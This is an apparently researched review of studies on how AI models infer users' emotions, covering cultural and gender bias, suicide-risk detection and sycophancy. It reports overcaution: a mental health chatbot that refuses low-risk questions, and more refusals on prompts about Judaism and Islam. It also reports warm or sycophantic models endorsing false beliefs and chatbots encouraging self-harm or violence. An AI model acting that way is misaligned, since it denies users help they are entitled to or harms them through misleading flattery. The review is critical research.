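A model can predict what people usually feel and still represent each emotion too narrowly. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares how people and models connect emotions with appraisals. Seventy-two Americans and eight models read everyday scenarios from a set of 270. Each scenario described a situation ("Imagine that you recently…") and named one of 15 emotions that "you felt", such as guilt. The participants and models rated the situation from 1 to 11 on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was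 or how much effort it took.

Each scenario is then a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and each emotion is a cloud of points. The researchers calculated

*separation ratio* = *average distance between emotions* / *average distance within an emotion*

The distance between two clouds is roughly how far the points in one would have to move to form the other. To find the distance within an emotion, the researchers randomly split its scenarios in half and measured the distance between the halves.

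Every model had a higher ratio than the human participants. The models' appraisals varied less from one case of guilt to the next and differed more between guilt and other emotions. A simple classifier given only the appraisals identified the emotion with an F1 between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models, but only 0.26 for people. The models also agreed with one another more closely than different groups of people did.

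Some of the variation among people is noise, but much of it reflects lasting differences between them. People who rated some scenarios unusually tended to rate others unusually in the same way (the correlation between two halves of their answers was 0.66).

A made-up example shows why this is a problem for an assistant. People who feel guilty have typically caused harm they could have avoided. A man who forgot his friend's birthday fits this pattern, and an assistant can sensibly suggest that he apologise. A woman who survived a car crash that killed her friend may also feel guilty, although she knows she could not have prevented it. Both would call the feeling guilt, and a test item might well accept that label for both, but advice about making amends would be useless to her and perhaps hurtful. An assistant that has correctly identified an emotion still needs to find out how the user sees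 the event.

The difference between models and people is unlikely to disappear as models improve. The two newest models in the study, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, varied least within each emotion and separated the emotions most. The researchers also examined versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive points in its training. Variation within an emotion was already low after the first stage, in which the model learns from internet text. Sharp boundaries between emotions appeared in a later stage that included a lot of reasoning material. The final training, which turns the model into an assistant, changed little.

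Instructions didn't solve the problem either. Telling a model to answer as a person of a particular nationality left the pattern essentially the same. Personality descriptions such as "neurotic" made the answers more varied, but the descriptions that increased the variety most also made the answers less like those people gave.

### Different cultures

Even if models can't anticipate individual differences, they could still learn what is typical in the user's culture. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and what they treat as "culture" ranges from a language to a sentence in the prompt.

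*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses native language as a proxy for culture. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili labelled translations of the same scenarios, of which 1,166 were text only. Their labels can differ because, for instance, white lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to others. The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the native speakers' majority answer on an average of 47% of the text scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it 62% of the time in English and 30% in Japanese.

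Dai and colleagues chose the scenarios because language models had given different answers to them in different languages. This is a sensible way to find cultural differences, but it also selects cases in which models are inconsistent, so the 47% does not estimate how often a model would misread an ordinary message from a user in a particular culture, such as a Japanese user.

The models chose high-activation emotions such as surprise and anger too often, and calmer ones too rarely. In Japanese, the share of sadness and embarrassment in their answers was typically about 20 percentage points too low. This is evidence against a general tendency to label users as sad and helpless, which the grievance example and Tak's results might suggest. The direction of a model's errors seems to depend on the language and the task.

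*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) also represents culture by native language, but uses 6,792 works of art instead of everyday situations. English, Chinese and Arabic speakers said what emotion each work evoked, and the majority answer was the same in all three languages for only 14% of the works. For example, an image of a solitary person watching the moon made Chinese speakers sad but English and Arabic speakers content. The results are weak evidence of how accurately models read emotion in text, because responding to a painting is different from expressing feelings in a message. They are useful mainly because the models tested are newer, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

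None of the 16 models reached 50% overall. All did best on English viewers, and nearly all did worst on Arabic viewers. GPT-5.5 scored 59% for English, 42% for Chinese and 32% for Arabic. Its overall score of 44% was below that of some small open models, so greater general ability didn't bring much knowledge of this kind.

However, the models could learn these cultural differences. Chen and colleagues built a database of the emotions that particular images, such as a full moon, tend to evoke in each culture. With the relevant entries in its prompt, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 42% to 61% for Chinese viewers, but only from 32% to 38% for Arabic viewers. Open models trained on the viewers' answers reached 66–69% overall. But even among viewers who shared a language, about a quarter to a third of votes went to an emotion other than the majority's choice. A model that knew exactly how Chinese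 viewers typically respond would therefore still often be wrong about a particular Chinese viewer.

### Nationality in the prompt

Developers can also tell a model which country to represent. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) tested this in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, using events that people from 15 countries had described in the 1990s. Each person had recalled an event that made them feel one of seven emotions, so the correct labels come from the writers themselves. Six models labelled English versions of 5,250 events while playing a person from each of the 15 countries in turn ("You are a person from Zambia").

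GPT-4o's average accuracy was between 72% and 75% whichever nationality it played. Accuracy varied much more with the writer's country, from 62% for events from China to 80% for events from Austria and Malawi. Playing a Chinese person raised accuracy on the Chinese events to 67%, but matching the role to the writer's country usually brought no such gain.

GPT-4o did better on events from Malawi, Honduras and India than on events from Sweden, New Zealand and the United States, so its results don't support the idea that models understand Western writers better. Scores may differ between countries because some countries' accounts are shorter, vaguer or less well translated. The participants were students, who may not be typical of their countries. A language model might do better or worse when it reads a Chinese user's own words in Chinese.

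Across countries, the models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust. They also labelled anger, disgust and shame as sadness more often than the reverse. If an assistant responds to an angry user as though she were sad, she may feel that it has misunderstood her.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers models gave when playing the role of European Americans or Latin Americans with the answers of actual members of those cultures. In an earlier study, 598 European American and Latin American participants had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some of these emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, connect people with others, while pride and anger assert the individual. Latin Americans said they would express the connecting emotions more strongly than the asserting ones,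 and European Americans said the opposite.

Six models answered the same questions 190 times in each role. All six reproduced the Latin American pattern correctly, but they also gave European Americans that pattern, with more friendliness and guilt than pride and anger. This is surprising, because European Americans have written a large share of the text that models learn from. One possible reason is that developers train assistants to be friendly and considerate, and some of this remains when they play a role. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Their study also measures the emotions models predict a typical member of a group would express, not how well they interpret an actual user's message.

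The models' answers varied much less than people's did, and making their output more random hardly helped. So even when a model is right about a group on average, it may understate how much the group's members differ.

In two of these studies, models judged emotions better with English instructions than with instructions in the local language. Bhattacharyya and colleagues first used Spanish instructions for the Latin American roles, and all six models came closer to the human results after a switch to English. On Dai and colleagues' scenarios with pictures, the open model Gemma 3 27B was right about Japanese speakers' feelings 30% of the time with Japanese instructions and 44% with English ones. Arabic instructions also worked better than Japanese ones. Developers who translate an assistant's instructions into the user's language should therefore check that its judgments don't get worse.

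### Gender and religion

Models also rely on stereotypes about men and women. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) used the same 1990s collection of events as Turdubaeva and Lee. They told five models to answer as a man or as a woman and to name the main emotion they would feel. For "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", a model answered "anger" as a man and "sadness" as a woman.

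Over about 7,600 events, the models gave "anger" 13,173 times when answering as a man and 7,042 times as a woman. They gave "sadness" 6,886 times as a man and 10,635 times as a woman. All five models showed the same pattern, but Llama 2 70B gave "anger" about five times as often for men as for women, while Mistral 7B and GPT-4 had smaller differences. Some words appeared only for one gender, such as "hysteria" for women and "bravery" for men.

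Men and women might respond differently to such events, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared the models' answers with the emotions that people in the collection had reported. The stereotypes didn't match those reports. In one set of results, the models recognised 93% of the anger events when they answered as a man, but only 51% of their "anger" answers were correct. When they answered as a woman, they recognised only 49% of the anger events, but 81% of their "anger" answers were correct. Anger usually involves the thought that someone has treated you unfairly and that you can object, so an assistant that mistakes a woman's anger for sadness may console her when she wants to complain.

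These are old models, and the researchers told them to take on a gender, which users rarely ask an assistant to do. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, telling models about the writers' demographics hardly changed their accuracy. This suggests that stereotypes matter less when a writer's own words are available, though average accuracy could hide errors that go in opposite directions for men and women. Researchers could test a current assistant for this problem by sending it the same message with small changes that suggest a man or a woman wrote it, then comparing the replies.

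The same group also studied religion, which, unlike gender, comes with explicit values and teachings about how to feel. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) found that models stigmatised Judaism and Islam and refused to answer far more often when the prompt involved these religions. They blame cultural bias in the models and language researchers' tendency to discuss religion mostly in connection with toxic language. If an assistant declines to discuss feelings mainly with Jewish and Muslim users, they receive worse help than everyone else, even if refusing seems like a cautious way to avoid stereotypes.

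Neither of these studies covers race, autistic users or speakers of a dialect, so their results may not apply to those groups. Autistic users are particularly worth testing separately because many of them, like some other people, prefer to say exactly what they mean. A model scores higher on FACET if it assumes that "So do you have any specific suggestions?" isn't a sincere question. A model that improves at detecting hidden dissatisfaction in FACET could therefore misread these users' sincere questions more often. Researchers could measure this by adding sincere versions of the same questions and checking how often a model wrongly infers a hidden feeling.

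## When does detecting distress help the user?

An assistant that took every message literally would miss people in danger who don't say so, though it would avoid misreading sincere questions. A former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health writes in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, add that people often communicate distress indirectly and that clinicians detect crises only slightly better than chance.

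Sometimes only an AI assistant has the chance to notice a user's distress. Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI assistant in a mental health crisis. They turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. An assistant can recognise a disclosure like hers without inferring anything, but deciding what to do next is hard.

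Inference matters more when the request is ordinary. Suppose a user who has been writing about feeling useless asks for help with a goodbye letter to her sister. The user may be moving abroad or planning to die. An assistant that considers only the request will correct the grammar. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found this weakness in August 2026 when it simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models almost never encouraged suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models aren't good at detecting distress behind a task.

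### What developers look for

The best-known figures on how often users show signs of crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for example through delusions, and mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
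| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users for July 2025, so 0.15% is about a million people a week. Their conversations contained certain indicators, but nobody confirmed that they were at risk. The same person can count in more than one row. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change a lot as its methods improved. Its posts from May 2026 describe new safeguards but don't update the percentages.

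OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise these signs, using detailed guides that outside experts reviewed. ChatGPT may then try to calm the conversation, suggest professional help or show a crisis line. If a user seems to be replacing other people with ChatGPT, it should encourage contact with those people, even though a dependent user may be good for business. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI told users in September 2025 that this model follows safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

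According to *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic uses a separate classifier to check Claude.ai conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner offers the user a helpline or a chat with a trained person. A novelist may therefore see the banner even though Anthropic has concluded nothing about how she feels. If a user or someone else reports a concern directly, Anthropic uses a different procedure to judge how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

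A single message often contains too little information to detect distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they are only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note can affect later conversations, even ones in which the user shows no sign of distress, so its effects can last longer than those of a clumsy reply.

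### Most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk of suicide. Suppose also that its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The sensitivity and specificity are assumptions, not measurements of any company's system.

- True alarms: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Positive predictive value: 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

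The detector misses 150 people at risk, and about seven out of eight of its alarms are for people who are not at risk. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its October figures, where it compares detection to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

OpenAI's system probably has a higher specificity than the imaginary detector's 99%, because that detector flags 1.1% of all users, seven times the share that OpenAI reported. If 0.15% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, false alarms can't exceed 0.15% of users. But in that case, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the flagged people were at risk, or how many people at risk the system missed.

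Published tests of other detectors suggest realistic error rates. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Verily, tested Verily's crisis filter and a general moderation tool from OpenAI on two sets of messages. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, studied the company's mental health support chatbot, Ash. They used a language model to search real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The table applies each detector's measured rates to the same million users, with one decision per user.

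| Detector and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter, Verily's messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1,485 | 8,000 | 16% |
| Verily filter, NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1,473 | 141,000 | 1% |
| OpenAI moderation tool, Verily's messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 629 | 1,000 | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation tool, NVIDIA's messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1,323 | 101,000 | 1% |
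| Language model, Ash conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 1,500 | 8,400 | 15% |

The results depend heavily on the test. Language models wrote Verily's 1,800 test messages. Half described a crisis, and 91% of those stated the danger outright. The other half were about matters such as appointments, bills and lab results. A filter can separate these halves even if it can't tell a suicidal person from someone venting after a bad day. On 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA dataset, Verily's filter wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

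Stamatis and colleagues have better evidence about everyday use, because they studied real conversations. Clinicians who hadn't seen the language model's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others. Its positive predictive value was therefore 55%, compared with 15% in the table. The difference comes almost entirely from the base rate, which was 1% among people who had chosen a mental health app. A developer who moved the same model to a general assistant would get many more false alarms for each correct one. Six cases are too few to establish the sensitivity, which could plausibly be as low as 54%.

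The table probably understates the problem in one respect, because assistants check many messages per user. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Real errors are not independent, because detectors tend to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime writers or users with a dark sense of humour.

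### Gentle and drastic responses

Whether a positive predictive value of 12% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. Call this value *p*. Let *B* be how much a response benefits a person at risk and *C* how much it harms a person who isn't. The response does more good than harm on average if

*p* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

With the assumed detector, *B* has to be more than 7.4 times as large as *C*, because there are 7.4 false alarms for each true one.

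A gentle question easily meets this condition. If the assistant asks the woman with the goodbye letter, "Is this for a trip, or are you thinking about ending your life?", a traveller will be briefly surprised and then say where she is going, while a person at risk gets an opening to talk. Asking does little harm, but it is not a dependable test, because many people at risk deny suicidal thoughts.

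By contrast, an assistant that used the same detector to call the police or alert a relative automatically would expose 9,985 people who were not at risk in order to reach 1,350 who were. Some of them might have written about an illness or a relationship that their family doesn't know about. The benefit to a person in danger could still be enormous, so the formula doesn't rule out such alerts, but it does mean that a developer needs much better evidence before sending one.

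One way to make detecting distress more helpful is to add a human check, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. An adult user can name a friend or relative in advance, who must accept the role. If the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case and try to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. OpenAI admits that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

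If reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 1,215 true alarms and about 500 false ones would remain of the original 11,335, raising the positive predictive value to 71%. But the system would then miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk instead of 150, and strangers would have read parts of thousands of private conversations. Trusted Contact also makes false alarms less harmful, because users have agreed to the feature and chosen who will be notified.

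### Missed crises

A model that recognises a crisis may still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the messages of a user in distress over suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, the clinicians also revised, approved and weighted a list of things a good reply should do. Three language models checked the replies against these lists.

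The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for identifying the crisis, 70.3% of those for directing the user to help and only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for identifying the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. The model did offer some route to human help in most of those conversations, which makes the omissions less alarming, but in 5.5% of them it offered none.

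Recognition was also the item clinicians agreed on least. They gave the same judgment 75.1% of the time, partly because they had no shared rule on whether a reply must name the user's distress or can simply respond to it. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall opinion of a reply, and longer replies tended to change the ranking. The test could not measure false alarms because every user in it was in distress.

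Chatbots also have trouble responding well to distress in longer conversations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in 86% of scenarios with several turns. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots responded almost identically when a user first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but differed widely after the user declined the suggestion to get help. The chatbots that stopped suggesting help soonest tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, and newer versions stopped sooner than older ones.

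That last result is compatible with Transluce's finding that newer models connect people with human support more often, because a model can get better at suggesting help but worse at suggesting it again after a refusal. Transluce also found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Detectors can miss distress that the assistant itself recognises. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. In 20,000 conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicide risk or self-harm that the app's safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the model talking to the user still offered crisis resources. One user had explained a private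 code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the model recognised the meaning and gave a crisis line.

This is the strongest evidence for letting an assistant infer distress from context. If the assistant had been allowed to respond only to explicit statements, that user would have gotten no help. The other three users got no crisis resources in the relevant conversation. One of them had used only the letters "SH", which the clinicians thought could mean self-harm. Another later wrote that the conversation had made the urge to self-harm go away, so a conversation can sometimes help a user even when the assistant doesn't follow the protocol.

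### When caution hurts

The same caution that protects some users can leave others without an answer. In one of the tests by Stamatis and colleagues, Ash directly answered very low-risk questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, only 5% of the time. Three versions of GPT-5 always answered them. Ash gave direct answers 27% of the time to slightly riskier questions, including what to do about a friend who might be suicidal. Someone trying to save a friend needs that answer, and withholding it doesn't seem to protect anyone. Claude seems to avoid this problem, at least in Anthropic's tests, where the Claude 4.5 models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm.

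Ni and Yang argue that a sudden refusal can harm a distressed user. They describe a post on the social network RedNote by someone who felt that a chatbot had offered complete empathy, then felt rejected and alone when a safety warning cut the conversation short. Other users have called scripted referrals "unsettling" or complained that they had to fight to get empathy. Ni and Yang compare the sudden refusal to a therapist abruptly dropping a client, and they worry that such users will stop looking for help altogether.

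The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and a few users' reports. Ni and Yang acknowledge that empirical evidence will take time. Nobody can tell from these reports how common the harm is, or whether users would have been better off if the conversation had continued. The complaints fit with *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which evaluated models' responses to mental health crises and criticised their reliance on formulaic replies that often didn't match the user's situation.

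Ni and Yang propose instead that the assistant acknowledge what the user said, explain in plain language which limit applies, and offer at least two safe options, such as a breathing exercise or help with a message to a friend. Most of this would do little harm if the user turned out not to be distressed. Their advice to match the intensity of the user's feelings is riskier, because intensity is what models judge worst from text. "I can hear how strong this feels" will sound strange to someone who was joking.

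False alarms might also teach people to hide their feelings. If people in danger softened their wording to avoid a helpline message, as one PAIR user did to avoid exaggerated readings, an oversensitive detector would miss more of them over time. None of the studies of detection measured whether this happens. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, also notes that the industry hasn't agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what an appropriate response is.

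### Do responsive replies make people feel better?

Crises are rare, and most of the emotion an assistant encounters is ordinary sadness, worry or irritation. The argument for inferring these emotions is that people do better when a reply fits how they feel. Stamatis and colleagues cite early meta-analyses in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and distress, but the improvement may have come from something other than inferring emotion, such as good advice.

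In an early controlled trial in 2017, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile compared Woebot, a scripted chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, with an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more among the young adults who used Woebot. Woebot asked users how they felt and matched its sympathetic replies to their answers. The trial therefore supports responding to feelings that people report, which a developer can do without inferring emotions.

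In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised study of chatbot use and loneliness with 981 people. Some typed to a chatbot, while others talked to one with a neutral or an emotionally engaging voice. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. This doesn't prove that the chatbot made them lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The study varied how much emotion the chatbot expressed, not how well it understood the user's emotions.

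The app in *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question because it uses an inferred emotion to decide how to help. It estimates how intense a feeling is and how much control the user has over its cause, then chooses among four strategies. If the feeling is mild and the user can change the situation, the app usually suggests a practical step, such as starting with the easiest part of a task. It usually suggests something like slow breathing when the feeling is strong and the user can't change the situation.

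To test PAIR's effects on people, the researchers had the 19 users rate their feelings before and after each conversation. Valence rose by an average of 0.53 points on the nine-point scale. It rose by 1.34 points when users started out feeling bad (4 or below) and fell by 0.11 when they started out feeling good (7 or above). However, the study had no control group, and bad moods tend to improve and good moods tend to fade on their own, which would produce the same pattern. Describing a problem may also help by itself, and one user said that writing it down made it feel smaller. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations from an effect of the app.

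Their other results give little reason to think that the app's inferences improved users' moods. PAIR uses its estimates mainly to choose among four strategies, and moods improved by similar amounts with all four. The choice may not matter, or the app may have chosen well each time, and only assigning strategies at random could show which. Feeling understood was associated with a slightly larger improvement in mood, but the correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation, and users felt understood whether or not the app's estimates were accurate.

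One sign that misunderstanding might matter is that users' valence fell by 0.27 points on average in sessions where they corrected PAIR, but rose by 0.56 in the others. However, PAIR prompted users for a correction only after they had given it a low rating for understanding, so these conversations had already gone badly. Many of the corrections were also about facts or unsuitable advice rather than emotions.

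Li, Liang and colleagues compared empathetic and non-empathetic versions of a physical activity coach. Their study is closer to a proper test, but it was too small, and the two versions were too similar, to settle the question.

None of these studies separates the benefit of inferring an emotion from the benefit of patient questions and sensible advice. A trial could do so by having the same model write every reply with the same warmth and practical advice. The model would adapt its replies to an emotion inferred from the user's own message for a randomly chosen half of users, and from someone else's message for the rest. If both groups felt equally helped a few weeks later, that would suggest the benefit came from the warmth and advice rather than from inferring the user's emotion.

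## How can reading a user's emotion lead to flattery or manipulation?

An assistant that infers a user's emotion to comfort her can also use that inference to flatter her or get something from her. In each case, the assistant changes its reply based on how it thinks she feels, and the reply changes what she believes or does. This can do harm if the assistant misreads her, for example by consoling her when she is angry and wants to complain. It can also do harm when the reading is correct, because knowing how she feels doesn't determine what the assistant should tell her.

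Suppose Maria's colleague presents her analysis as his own in a meeting. She describes the meeting to an assistant and asks whether he wronged her. The assistant correctly infers that she is hurt. It could sympathise and mention that he may have thought the slides belonged to the team, or sympathise and tell her that he stole her work. She would probably prefer the second reply, but it might end her working relationship with him. Reading her feelings more accurately wouldn't stop the assistant from giving that reply.

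### Warm models and wrong answers

The clearest evidence that a model can do harm without misreading a user's emotion comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, adding empathy and validation but keeping the content the same. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

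The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user, such as a statement that the user felt sad, or with a wrong answer the user believed.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
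|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last estimate comes from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly, so emotional language in general doesn't explain the result for sadness.

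In one example, a user has been feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the mistake, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Some of the errors could be dangerous. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a user asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and a warm model's reply suggested that it can sometimes bring relief.

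The users in these tests said they were sad, so the models didn't have to infer it. The problem was in how the models responded. If warm models respond the same way to sadness they infer, which the study didn't test, better emotion inference would spread the problem to users who never mention how they feel.

Training a model on new replies can damage it in ways unrelated to warmth. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would probably miss the warm models' extra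 errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The models date from 2024, and current assistants may handle the same messages better. Few people mention their sadness while asking a trivia question, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may overstate the risk if such messages are rare. They suggest two explanations but didn't test either. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from their training text to link warmth with agreement. The people who rate replies during training may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

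### Agreement that feels like support

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, as when it agrees that the Earth is flat. It is harder to recognise in personal matters, where nobody can look up the right answer. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear that she didn't, and a sycophantic model can tell her so even though this contradicts what she wrote.

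*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

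Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with people who got non-sycophantic ones.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
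|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. The 2025 preprint of the same paper suggests that participants were less willing to make repairs partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

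The results for people's own conflicts are the most realistic but also the hardest to interpret. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. They measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not their actions. They also compared two kinds of AI advice without a no-advice group, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic model making people more willing to apologise.

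In the first experiment, a warm, human-like tone made no difference to people's judgments, but a reply that took their side distorted them. This is compatible with the study of warm models, because training a model to be warm can also make it agree with users more. An assistant that sounds kind to Maria isn't necessarily flattering her. To find out whether it is, a developer would have to check whether its replies still mention what the colleague may have been thinking.

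None of these experiments measured whether the models inferred an emotion, and a model can flatter users without doing so. Companies that train models on users' ratings have a reason to keep the flattery, because people like it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

### Months of agreement

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much longer exchanges. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had come to psychological harm while using chatbots. Many believed they had made scientific breakthroughs or that the chatbot was conscious. Most of the conversations with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories, and its labels agreed moderately well with human annotators'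 labels (kappa = 0.57).

In the paper's main results, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, though its introduction puts the figure at more than 80%. Both figures include "reflective summaries", in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to show understanding, as many therapists do. These made up 36% of the chatbots' messages. A clearer sign of sycophancy is that 37.5% of the messages gave the user or the user's ideas some grand significance, for example by describing an idea as worth billions.

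Some of the worst replies came when the chatbot had easily recognised the user's feelings. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their pain in 66% of cases, but they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56%, and they encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots validated their feelings in 60% of cases, encouraged the violence in 33% and discouraged it in 17%. (One passage in the source gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusing it with the figure for discouragement.) One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first bring her back and then take revenge with her.

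After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most attached users may have both talked longer and written more romantic messages.

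Everyone in the study had reported harm, and it had no comparison group of similar users who were unharmed, so the logs can't show how common such harm is or how much of it the chatbots caused. They show that chatbots kept validating users' feelings long after the beliefs behind those feelings had become delusional. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on transcripts from 18 such users and found that these chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such conversations.

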